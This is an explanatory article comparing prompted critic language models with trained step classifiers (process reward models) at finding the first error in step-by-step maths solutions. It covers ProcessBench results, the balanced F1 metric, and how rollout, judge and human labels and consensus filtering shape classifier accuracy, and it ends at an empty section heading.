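# Prompted critic language models and trained step classifiers compared at locating reasoning errors

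## What are prompted critics and trained step classifiers, and how is error location scored?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually solve mathematics problems by writing out the solution in steps. A solution can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited people with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics to check model-written solutions step by step. On two sets of olympiad-level problems, these experts found mistakes in 32% and 52% of the solutions that had reached the right answer, all of which would pass a check of the final answer alone.

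Researchers use two main kinds of model to find the first error in a solution. A prompted critic is a general or reasoning language model that is asked to check the solution and name the faulty step, but has not been trained specifically for that task. A step classifier is a language model trained on many labelled steps, and it outputs one number per step and no text. Step classifiers are a type of process reward model (PRM), which is any model trained to judge the steps of a solution and not only its final answer. They are called "reward" models because their scores can serve as rewards for another model in reinforcement learning.

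A third design, the trained reasoning verifier, combines the two. Developers train it to check steps, and it writes out its reasoning before judging them. In *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call the step classifier "discriminative" and the reasoning verifier "generative". "Verifier" alone can mean any of the three designs.

### The task

Most later work has kept the task format from *ProcessBench*. The input is a problem P and a solution split into n steps, s_0 to s_(n−1). The output is an integer i, where −1 means the verifier found no error and a value of 0 or more means the earliest error is in step s_i. Steps are numbered from zero, so an output of 2 refers to the third step.

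*ProcessBench* is a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with known answers. It contains 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and the olympiad-level sets OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Each step is a paragraph. Because language models divide their solutions into paragraphs inconsistently, Zheng and colleagues had another model re-divide them, aiming for one complete piece of reasoning per paragraph. The division affects an error's index, so the same error could be at index 2 under one division and index 5 under another.

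What counts as an error also depends partly on convention. The *ProcessBench* instructions list wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts and missing justifications, the last only if they affect the validity of the solution. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) labelled the steps of written proofs with the help of Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. They note that their labels can differ from those in *ProcessBench* on steps that are true but poorly justified. The same judgement by a verifier can therefore be scored as correct on one benchmark and wrong on another.

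One *ProcessBench* case, with the identifier math-22, shows the task at a convenient size. The problem asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A small language model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, wrote a solution that comes down to this:

- Step 0: the cosine function repeats every 360°.
- Step 1: 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2: cos θ = cos(180° − θ), so cos 208° = cos(−28°).
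- Step 3: cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.
- Step 4: n = 28.

Step 2 is wrong because it drops the minus sign in the identity cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ. The correct answer is 152. The expert label is 2.

Step 3 is a true statement about cosines, and step 4 follows from it, yet both carry the solution further towards a false answer. A careful annotator could justify marking either step correct or incorrect, so *ProcessBench* asks only for the earliest error. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) keeps each solution up to its first wrong step and discards the rest. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, a later step is wrong if it uses the earlier mistake as a premise, and correct if it ignores or retracts the mistake. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues mark everything after the first failure as incorrect.

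Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, have a simpler formulation that labels beginnings of solutions instead of single steps. Let y_t be 1 if there is an error anywhere in steps s_0 to s_t, and 0 otherwise. Adding more steps cannot remove an error (leaving aside solutions that go back and correct themselves), so y_(t+1) ≥ y_t. For the cosine solution, the labels are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. The first 1 marks the error's location, so nobody has to decide whether step 3 is right in itself.

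### How a step classifier arrives at a location

A language model turns the text at each position into a list of numbers, and its last layer converts that list into probabilities for the next word. To build a step classifier, developers replace this last layer with a small scoring layer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used two linear layers for this in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. The rest of the network keeps what it learned from ordinary text and mathematics, and further training adapts it to scoring steps.

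To check a solution, a program joins the problem and the steps into one text, with a separator after every step, and runs the model over it once. At each separator the scoring layer gives a number:

r_t = σ(f(P, s_0, …, s_t))

Here f is the network with its scoring layer, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A score near 1 means "probably correct". Some designs, including that of Jia and colleagues, output the probability of an error instead, so their scale is reversed. The model processes text from left to right, so r_t depends only on the problem and the steps up to s_t.

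Training needs a label y_t for each step, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The usual training loss for a step is −y_t log r_t − (1 − y_t) log(1 − r_t), which is small when the score agrees with the label and grows without limit as the model becomes confidently wrong. The labels come from three main sources:

- Human labels. People read each step and mark it. The best-known collection, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 such marks on model-written solutions to MATH problems.
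- Rollout labels. A language model continues the solution from a given step several times, and a program compares the resulting answers with the known one. Zhang and colleagues ran eight continuations per step and counted the step as correct if at least one of them reached the right answer.
- Judge labels. A prompted language model reads the solution and marks the steps. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general model, so here a prompted critic in effect writes the training data for a step classifier.

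Rollout labels measure whether a model can reach the right answer from a given step, which is slightly different from whether the step is correct. A strong model that continues the cosine solution after step 2 might correct the lost sign and arrive at 152, and step 2 would then go into the training set as correct. The choice of label source greatly affects how well a classifier locates errors.

To convert the scores into a single index, evaluators pick a threshold c and report the first step whose score falls below c, or −1 if no score does. For a classifier with two output classes, "correct" and "wrong", 0.5 is the natural choice because it selects the more probable class. Other classifiers produce scores with no obvious cut-off. For two of these, Zheng and colleagues found the threshold that worked best on the GSM8K problems, then used it everywhere. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical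 and scientific reasoning, instead sets a separate threshold for each subject using 40 held-out solutions, half of them sound.

On the cosine solution, a step classifier returns five scores, and it locates the error correctly if the first two are above the threshold and the third is below it. Alibaba's Qwen team has published actual scores from its classifier Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B for a simpler *ProcessBench* case. Neighbours put 18 pink plastic flamingos on a lawn, take a third of them back, return those painted white, and later add 18 more pink ones. The problem asks how many more pink flamingos than white there are. Numbering from 0, the solution goes wrong at step 1, which counts 18 pink flamingos after the painting when there are only 12. The classifier scores the four steps 1.0, 0.19, 0.98 and 1.0. With a threshold of 0.5, step 1 is the first to fall below it, which matches the expert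 label shown in the documentation of EvalScope's *ProcessBench* test.

In that example, steps 2 and 3 contain wrong results, 36 pink flamingos and a difference of 30, but the classifier still rates them as almost certainly correct. Each result does follow from the number before it. Zhang and colleagues had also removed all steps after the first wrong one from the training data, so the classifier was never trained to score them. The task uses only the first low score.

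Taking the first low score as the error location is less reliable on long solutions. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags a sound step 2% of the time, independently at each step. It would pass only about 84% of sound solutions with 8.7 steps, the average length of sound OlympiadBench solutions. In a flawed solution, a false alarm before the real error makes the predicted location wrong, regardless of how the classifier scores the faulty step.

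### How a prompted critic arrives at a location

A prompted critic is a language model instructed to find errors, with no new layer and no labels. Zheng and colleagues wrote a short prompt that gives the problem, then the solution with each paragraph between numbered tags, starting from 0. They ask the model to review the solution paragraph by paragraph and return the index of the paragraph with the earliest error, or −1 if there is none, in a box at the end. The model can reason in any form, and a program extracts the number from the box, so the method uses no scores or threshold.

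The full exchange for the cosine solution is on record, with QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from late 2024, as the critic. It accepts paragraph 0, then redoes the subtraction in paragraph 1 and accepts that too. At paragraph 2, it checks the claimed symmetry by going through known identities and then trying a number. The cosine of 150° is −√3/2, the negative of the cosine of 30°, so the claimed identity fails. The critique ends with a boxed 2, the index of that paragraph.

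A step classifier cannot run a trial like the one with 30°. It has only one pass through the network to detect an error, while a critic can write at length about a doubtful step. Zheng and colleagues see this capacity for extra reasoning as the critics' advantage. A critic also reads the entire solution before it starts writing, so an absurd final answer can prompt it to look for the cause in earlier steps.

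The drawback of a prompted critic is less predictable output. A language model normally picks its words with some randomness, so two runs on the same solution can give different verdicts. One remedy is voting: sampling several verdicts from one critic and taking the most common. Zheng and colleagues did this with eight samples for every open model they tested. Some replies contain no usable step number, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, for example, count these as wrong.

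### Balanced F1

Flawed solutions and sound ones call for separate counts. Error accuracy, E, is the share of flawed solutions for which the verifier names exactly the right step. Correct accuracy, C, is the share of sound solutions that it passes as free of error. *ProcessBench* combines them in their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × E × C / (E + C)

The benchmark's name for this score is F1. The term "balanced F1" distinguishes it from the usual statistical F1, which combines precision and recall. A verifier's overall score is the unweighted average of its balanced F1 on the four problem sets.

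OlympiadBench has 661 flawed and 339 sound solutions. On these, GPT-4o, OpenAI's general model of 2024, has an error accuracy of 45.8 and a correct accuracy of 58.4 when prompted as a critic. The harmonic mean is 2 × 45.8 × 58.4 / 104.2 = 51.3 (51.4 in the published results, which use unrounded figures). Zheng and colleagues also trained a model with 7 billion parameters as a step classifier on PRM800K. On the same solutions, it scores 35.7 and 87.3, with a harmonic mean of 2 × 35.7 × 87.3 / 123.0 = 50.7.

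The two F1 scores are almost equal and the two verifiers behave very differently. GPT-4o locates 303 of the 661 errors, but it also finds fault with 141 of the 339 sound solutions. The classifier locates only 236 errors and wrongly accuses 43 sound solutions. Someone who wants to filter out bad solutions and can afford to lose some good ones might prefer GPT-4o. Someone who has to follow up every alarm by hand would probably not. (Both models are old by now. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues put four commercial models of 2026 between 79.8 and 84.9 on the four-set average.)

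The ranking also depends on the scoring formula. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that use tools, scores first-error location as the share of all cases, with or without an error, that a model judges correctly. On OlympiadBench, that measure would give GPT-4o 50.1 and the classifier 53.2, reversing their order.

Balanced F1 uses the harmonic mean because it stays close to the lower of its two inputs. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, prompted as a critic on OlympiadBench, passes 99.1% of the sound solutions but locates 2.1% of the errors. A simple average would give it about 51, level with GPT-4o, while balanced F1 gives it 4.1. Improving the lower of the two accuracies also raises F1 more than improving the higher one. For small changes, a one-point gain in error accuracy (E) raises F1 (C/E)² times as much as a one-point gain in correct accuracy (C), or about six times as much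 for the PRM800K classifier.

Changing a classifier's threshold can raise both error accuracy and correct accuracy, rather than trading one for the other. Skywork-PRM-7B, one of the classifiers with the threshold fitted to GSM8K, has an error accuracy of 17.9, a correct accuracy of 31.9 and an F1 of 22.9 on OlympiadBench. Fitting the threshold to OlympiadBench itself raises these to 18.9, 48.1 and 27.1. Both accuracies rise because the classifier raises fewer false alarms on early steps, so the first step it flags is more often the real error.

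A score near 50 is also far above chance. Flawed OlympiadBench solutions average 8.9 steps. If every solution had nine steps, a guesser that answered "no error" half the time and otherwise picked a step at random would name the right step in 5.6% of flawed solutions (1/2 × 1/9) and pass 50% of the sound ones, for an F1 of 10. Answering "no error" a quarter of the time, which is the best rate, would raise the F1 only to 12.5. A guesser that favoured early steps would score somewhat higher, because most first errors occur there. With five steps, a typical length for GSM8K, the guesser that answers "no error" half the time gets 16.7.

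| Verifier, OlympiadBench | Error accuracy | Correct accuracy | Balanced F1 | Right answers, all 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 45.8 | 58.4 | 51.4 | 50.1% |
| PRM800K step classifier | 35.7 | 87.3 | 50.7 | 53.2% |
| Half-and-half guesser, nine steps | 5.6 | 50.0 | 10.0 | 20.6% |
| Always "no error" | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 33.9% |

Error accuracy scores a near miss the same as missing the error altogether. In a check reported in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 judged 200 solutions from the two easier *ProcessBench* sets. It named the exact step in 85 of the 100 flawed solutions and came within one step in 94, so nine of its fifteen misses were off by a single step. In some of those nine, the model may have noticed the effect of the error one step after its cause. Being one step off would only slightly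 inconvenience someone repairing the solution.

"Balanced F1" also has a second meaning. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) follows Hard2Verify, a human-annotated benchmark of open-ended problems, and computes it over individual steps, as the harmonic mean of the share of wrong steps that the verifier flags and the share of correct steps that it passes. A verifier can score well on this measure without ever identifying the first error exactly, so scores under the two definitions are not comparable.

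## Did prompted critics beat step classifiers in the first large comparison?

In *ProcessBench*, which Zheng and colleagues released in December 2024, a handful of prompted large language models beat every step classifier tested. The claim that prompted critics locate errors better than step classifiers goes back to this paper. Most of the critics lost to the best classifier, though, and the top open critic needed eight attempts per solution to beat it.

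An earlier and smaller comparison had seemed to favour classifiers. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 model-written solutions to five simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically and keeping track of shuffled objects. For each task, they trained a small model, PaLM 2 Otter, to find the first mistake in solutions to the other four, then tested it on the remaining one. On four of the five tasks, Otter named the right location more often than PaLM 2 Unicorn, a much larger model prompted with only three worked examples. On word sorting, Otter scored 22% and Unicorn 12%.

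But Unicorn had to name the error's location without reasoning first. When the researchers had it reason about each step in turn, it scored 56% on shuffled objects, against 38% for the small classifier. GPT-4, asked for a yes or no on each step, beat the classifier on all five tasks. So even in 2023, which method did better depended on which model served as the critic and how the researchers prompted it.

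### How Zheng and colleagues built the test

Twelve open Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, wrote the solutions. These comprise 400 solutions to problems from GSM8K and 1,000 each from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, listed roughly from easiest to hardest. Half of the solutions in each set reach the right final answer.

Three experts first read each solution and named the earliest wrong step, if any. When they disagreed, a fourth and, if needed, a fifth expert joined until three gave the same answer. If no three of the five agreed, the researchers discarded the solution, which removed about 30% of the solutions. The experts had reference solutions, because even doctoral students in mathematics hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem. The models under test received only the problem and the solution to check.

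The comparison covered six step classifiers and nineteen prompted critics. The classifiers had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Other groups had released five of them, including Math-Shepherd, which was trained on rollout labels. The sixth was the PRM800K classifier, which Zheng and colleagues trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a model specialised in mathematics. They first removed from the training data every problem that also appears in *ProcessBench*. The critics were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini, along with open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters.

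### The published ranking

| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, one sampled answer | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, vote of eight | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o, one answer | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, vote of eight | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| PRM800K step classifier, 7B | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
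| Skywork-PRM-7B, step classifier | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, step classifier | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |

o1-mini, a small reasoning model, came first by a wide margin. The five classifiers from other groups averaged between 26.6 and 42.1, well below the one that learned from PRM800K.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and both prompted critics and step classifiers have improved since. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) lists scores for a later 7-billion-parameter classifier, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, that average 73.5, just above the score for QwQ's vote. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, cite evidence that newer general models outperform even larger classifiers.

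Zheng and colleagues stress that the classifiers fell further behind as the problems got harder, which is certainly true of the five older ones. GPT-4o led Skywork-PRM-7B by 8 points on GSM8K and by 33 on Omni-MATH. On OlympiadBench, another of the five, RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B, scored 13.8, hardly better than the 12.5 a well-tuned random guesser would get. Poorly chosen thresholds explain little of this. With the best possible threshold for each problem set, Skywork-PRM-7B's average rises only from 42.1 to about 44.

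The PRM800K classifier did much better than the older classifiers as problems got harder. GPT-4o led it by 11 points on GSM8K but by less than one on OlympiadBench, and QwQ's lead shrank from 20 points to 7. Both leads grew again on Omni-MATH, to 9 and 17 points. Of the critics in the table, only o1-mini clearly widened its lead over the PRM800K classifier on the olympiad-level problems. The widening gap between critics and classifiers therefore reflects the weakness of the older classifiers at least as much as any general advantage of critics.

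### One answer instead of eight

In an appendix, Zheng and colleagues also score the open critics on a single answer instead of a vote over eight. They use greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable next word. QwQ's scores on the four problem sets then drop to 70.9, 56.3, 34.6 and 34.6, for an average of 49.1, which is 7 points below the PRM800K classifier.

| Prompted critic | Average F1, vote of eight | Average F1, one greedy answer |
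|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 71.5 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | 58.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 58.0 | 55.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 52.7 | 44.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 32.6 | 36.8 |
| Meta-Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 29.1 | 36.7 |

No other model gained as much from voting as QwQ, and a few did worse with it. Voting can help only if a model's most common verdict is better than a typical single verdict. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reported errors in nearly every solution, and voting made it do so more consistently, which lowered its average from 14.1 to 5.1.

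The two commercial models each gave a single answer per test case, with no voting over repeated attempts. GPT-4o's answer was greedy, while o1-mini's was sampled because OpenAI's interface did not allow other settings. Their leads over the PRM800K classifier therefore did not depend on repeated attempts, which multiply the computation needed for a critique. When every critic gave one answer, o1-mini, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct were the three of nineteen that beat that classifier. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct led by only 2 points, which could easily be chance, since each average has a standard error of about 1 point with this many test cases.

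QwQ's greedy score probably understates how well a single sampled answer would do. On OlympiadBench, switching from the vote to greedy decoding cut error accuracy from 61.4 to 37.8 and correct accuracy from 54.6 to 31.9. It is more likely that many greedy replies never reached a usable verdict, which counts as a failure on either kind of solution, than that the critic became stricter. A stricter critic would pass fewer correct solutions but would not usually miss so many more errors. Qwen's *QwQ-32B-Preview* documentation lists circular reasoning without a conclusive answer among the model's known faults. For the successor model, *QwQ 32B*, the developers recommend sampling over greedy decoding "to avoid endless repetitions". One sampled answer from QwQ would probably score between the greedy 49.1 and the voted 71.5, but the published results include only those two scores.

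Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had the same trouble with reasoning models as critics. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, they prompted several of them on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, and a substantial number of the replies contained no verdict that a program could extract. Some models started solving the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution, and others repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. One 14-billion-parameter model's accurate critiques were mostly under 3,000 tokens (word pieces), while its inaccurate ones clustered at 7,000 to 8,000. Changing a few words in the instructions could also move F1 by 3 to 4 points, more than Qwen2.5-72B's single-answer lead over the PRM800K classifier.

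### The same 7B model, prompted and trained

The comparison includes Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct in both roles, which removes differences in model size and prior training. The model averages 19.9 as a prompted critic, even with a vote over eight responses, and 56.5 after training on PRM800K as a step classifier.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
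| Prompted, vote of eight | 26.8 | 25.7 | 14.2 | 12.7 | 19.9 |
| Trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The prompted version accepts almost every solution. On OlympiadBench, it correctly locates 51 errors and wrongly flags 28 sound solutions, while the trained version locates 236 errors and wrongly flags 43 sound solutions. Most users would gladly accept the 15 extra false alarms that came with training in exchange for 185 more correctly located errors.

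A model built for solving problems may be an unusually poor critic, so this pairing could exaggerate the benefit of training. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a better critic, scoring 32.6 with a vote and 36.8 with one greedy answer, but the higher score is still about 20 points below the trained classifier's. The other four critics with 7 or 8 billion parameters average between 5.1 and 13.6, below the weakest classifier in the comparison. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, which is from the same family as the classifier's base model and ten times as large, averages 45.5 as a critic, still below the trained classifier.

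In late 2024, the strongest language models located errors better than the step classifiers in this comparison, and o1-mini led by 31 points with a single answer. The broader claim that prompting a model works better than training one does not hold at 7 billion parameters, the only size at which the data allow a direct test. *ProcessBench* does not show which method works better for large models, because its biggest classifiers had 8 billion parameters, while every open critic that beat the PRM800K classifier had at least 32 billion.

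### How far to trust the labels

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of the expert labels may be wrong, especially on the olympiad-level problems. Agreement on flawed solutions was lowest on Omni-MATH, where the first three experts agreed on the location of the error in only 47.8% of them. Another 25.6% needed a fourth expert. The remaining 26.6%, about 200 solutions, needed a fifth, so two of the five experts disagreed with the final label in those cases. Agreement was much higher on sound solutions, where the first three experts were unanimous 80.1% of the time.

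These percentages also give a rough estimate of how well an individual expert would have scored. Across all votes on the solutions kept in the benchmark, experts matched the final label 79% of the time on flawed Omni-MATH solutions and 92% on sound ones. o1-mini matched the labels almost as often, with accuracies of 74.8% and 91.7%. The comparison is imperfect because the experts' own votes determined the labels, which raises their figures, and the experts had reference solutions to help them.

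Labeling errors of this kind do not cast doubt on the large differences in the ranking. A wrong label lowers the scores of critics and classifiers alike, unless one of them tends to make the same mistakes as the experts. Even then, the gap on Omni-MATH between GPT-4o (53.5) and Skywork-PRM-7B (21.0) is too large for shared mistakes to matter much.

The discarded solutions probably include many of the most difficult cases, and nobody knows whether critics or classifiers would have done better on them. The researchers also removed the under 1% of solutions in which the experts had found no error but the final answer was wrong. That check catches an overlooked error only when it leads to a wrong answer. If the experts overlooked a flaw in a solution with the right answer, the benchmark counts the solution as sound and marks a verifier wrong for spotting the flaw. Such cases will affect scores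 more as verifiers improve.

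## Why did early step classifiers do badly, and what did better labels change?

At least three of the five older classifiers in *ProcessBench*, Math-Shepherd and two models that roughly follow its method, learned from rollout labels. A step's rollout label depends on how many continuations from that step reach the known answer. Zhang and colleagues ran eight continuations from each step and labeled the step correct if at least one reached the answer.

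A model that predicts c_t forecasts success instead of judging the step. Zhang and colleagues call this a value model, and training on rollout labels makes a classifier more like one.

The difference can cause both wrong and right steps to be mislabeled. Suppose a step is wrong, but the model still reaches the right answer in one continuation out of ten, by repairing the mistake or cancelling it with a second one. The chance that at least one of eight continuations reaches the right answer is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, so the wrong step will probably enter the training set as correct. Now suppose the step is right, but the problem is so hard that the model finishes it correctly only one time in ten. There is a 43% chance that all eight continuations fail and the program labels the step wrong. The true value of c_t is 0.1 in both cases, so running more continuations would measure it more precisely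 but wouldn't distinguish the two steps.

A stricter cut-off doesn't help either. Zhang and colleagues tried values from 1/8 to 7/8 on three million samples, and the classifiers got worse at locating errors as the cut-off rose.

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, measured both kinds of mistake by having four small models label the *ProcessBench* solutions through rollouts and comparing the results with the expert labels. Labels that placed the error too early came mostly from problems the model could rarely solve. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, labels that placed it too late came mostly from problems the model usually solved, which fits the idea that a capable model repairs errors as it goes. For a Llama model, the late labels were spread more evenly. A stronger rollout model should therefore produce fewer labels that are too early, but it may produce more that are too late.

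Zheng and colleagues point to a related problem. When a solution reaches the right answer through a wrong step, the rest of that solution is a successful continuation from the wrong step. Such cases make up about half of the right-answer solutions on Omni-MATH, but only 18.8% on MATH and 3.5% on GSM8K. Rollout labels should therefore become less reliable as problems get harder, and the older classifiers' performance did drop most on hard problems.

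### Rollout, judge and human labels compared

In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues published a test of how the source of labels affects step classifiers. They trained classifiers on four datasets and scored them on *ProcessBench*. Two of the datasets contain the same 860,000 solutions, labelled by rollouts in one and by a prompted judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, in the other.

| Training labels | Samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
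|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judge, same solutions | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Humans, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The solutions with rollout and judge labels are identical, so the 6-point difference comes from the labels alone. The further 10-point gain with human labels is harder to attribute to the labels because PRM800K contains different solutions. However, all of PRM800K's problems come from MATH, which makes its lead on the two olympiad-level sets more impressive.

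The exception is GSM8K, where rollout labels do better than both alternatives. On grade-school problems, a competent model nearly always finishes correctly from a sound step, and few right answers are reached through a wrong one. Both faults of rollout labels are therefore rare.

On OlympiadBench, the classifier trained on the Qwen team's rollout labels locates 12.7% of the errors and passes only 41.3% of the sound solutions. This would be expected if many sound steps in its training data were labeled "wrong" because the rollout model couldn't finish the problem. The judge-trained classifier errs in the other direction, passing 97.1% of sound solutions but locating only 24.7% of the errors.

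Developers kept using rollout labels partly because they usually tested classifiers on a different task, best-of-N selection. A model writes N solutions to a problem, the classifier scores them and picks the highest-scoring one, and only its final answer counts. With eight solutions per problem, the order of the label sources reverses. The Qwen team's rollout labels lead to 65.9% correct answers, judge labels to 65.3% and human labels to 64.9%. These differences are small, and taking the most common answer gets 66.2%, but the results would have given developers no reason to give up rollouts.

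Best-of-N also favours classifiers that mainly judge the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that four earlier classifiers, including Math-Shepherd and Skywork-PRM-7B, each gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. The final step usually states the answer, so these classifiers were partly checking results rather than reasoning.

### Consensus filtering

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic sources with consensus filtering, which keeps a solution for training only if the rollouts and the judge agree on where the first error is. About 40% of the 860,000 samples remained.

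Agreement is useful because the two sources tend to fail for different reasons. As a rough illustration, suppose each is right about the location 60% of the time, independently, and spreads its mistakes evenly over eight wrong verdicts. They would agree on the right location in 36% of cases and on a wrong verdict in 2%. The filter would keep 38% of the samples, and 95% of those would have correct labels.

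In practice, the mistakes of the rollouts and the judge are less independent. If a solution contains a subtle flaw but reaches the right answer, the rollouts will probably succeed and the judge may overlook the flaw too. If both miss it, the filter keeps a wrong label.

A classifier trained on the filtered 40% located errors about as well as one trained on the full set of judge labels, and much better than one trained on the full set of rollout labels. So at this scale, filtering reduced the amount of training data needed but did not improve on the judge's labels.

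For a larger run, the team started with three million rollout-labelled samples and kept 1.5 million after filtering. They also compared hard labels, which are 0 or 1, with soft labels, which use c_t as the target. The choice made little difference before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. A soft label of 0.6 on a sound step trains the classifier to treat the step as doubtful, even though the 0.6 reflects only the limits of the rollout model's ability.

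### The resulting classifiers

The team used this method to train Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. The prompted scores below come from *ProcessBench*, where each open critic's answer was the majority vote of eight samples.

| Verifier | Error accuracy, OlympiadBench | Correct accuracy, OlympiadBench | Average F1, all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 55.7 | 85.5 | 73.5 |
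| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 67.9 | 82.0 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, prompted | 19.5 | 97.3 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted (the judge) | 38.7 | 92.6 | 61.2 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, prompted | 61.4 | 54.6 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 80.2 | 95.6 | 87.9 |

Both classifiers beat the judge that helped label their data, the 7B model by 12 points and the 72B model by 17. The 7B model's overall lead over QwQ is only 2 points, too small to mean much on its own. QwQ is ahead on GSM8K and slightly ahead on MATH, but the 7B model leads by 10 points on OlympiadBench and 5 on Omni-MATH, the harder sets. Step classifiers' scores therefore don't have to collapse on hard problems, at least on this benchmark. o1-mini still leads the 72B classifier by almost 10 points.

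The cleanest comparison is between prompting and training the same model. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, the starting point for the larger classifier, averages 45.5 when prompted as a critic and 78.3 after training as a classifier. For the 7B version, the figures are 19.9 and 73.5. Training therefore beats prompting at 72 billion parameters too, at least in this family of models. The gain at that size is 33 points, but it falls to 17 when the baseline is the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is a better critic.

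Increasing model size from 7 to 72 billion parameters raises the prompted critic's score by 26 points but the trained classifier's by only 5.

### How a student can beat its judge

Ding and colleagues describe consensus filtering as distillation, meaning the transfer of a large model's skill to a smaller one. That would explain why a student trained on filtered labels comes close to its judge, but not why it scores 12 points higher. The student trained on 860,000 unfiltered judge labels scored only 46.5, well below the judge's 61.2.

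A better explanation is that the filter adds information the judge didn't have. The judge's prompt contains the problem and the solution but not the known answer, which the rollouts use. When a solution ends in a wrong answer but the judge finds no error, the rollouts will flag the last step if they haven't already flagged an earlier one, because a continuation can hardly change an answer the solution has already stated. The judge and the rollouts then disagree, so the filter removes the sample.

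The accuracies fit this account. The judge is lenient on OlympiadBench, passing 92.6% of sound solutions but locating only 38.7% of errors. Its 7B student's rate is 17 percentage points higher for locating errors and 7 points lower for passing sound solutions.

Training on many examples can also average out a judge's random mistakes, because they have no consistent pattern for the student to learn. This probably contributes less. If the judge's mistakes were mostly random between attempts, voting should remove many of them too, but voting over eight attempts raised its score only from 58.5 to 61.2.

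Training on the filtered part of the 860,000 samples only matched training on the judge's labels, and the jump to 73.5 came with a filtered set more than four times as large. Zhang and colleagues did not train a classifier on judge labels alone at that larger scale, so it is unclear how much of the jump came from the filter and how much from more data.

Ding and colleagues clean rollout labels without a judge. They estimate how often the rollout model solves each problem, which they call self-confidence, and discard problems where it is low. For the remaining problems, they assume that solutions with right answers contain no errors and run rollouts only on solutions with wrong answers. Rollouts tend to flag an error slightly too late, so Ding and colleagues also soften the labels of the two steps before the flagged one, dividing c_t by the self-confidence and capping the result at 1. For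 example, if a model solves a problem 80% of the time but succeeds in only three of eight continuations from one of those steps, c_t is 0.375 and the label is 0.375 / 0.8, or about 0.47, instead of 1.

Trained with this method on 101,000 samples from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 56.8, level with the PRM800K classifier. Adding samples from two other models raised the score to 59.1. Much of the early classifiers' weakness therefore came from avoidable noise in their labels. Some of the original fault remains, since even the better of the two new classifiers accepts only 47.8% of the error-free OlympiadBench solutions, against 87.3% for the PRM800K classifier, which was trained on human labels.

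### Right answers with wrong steps

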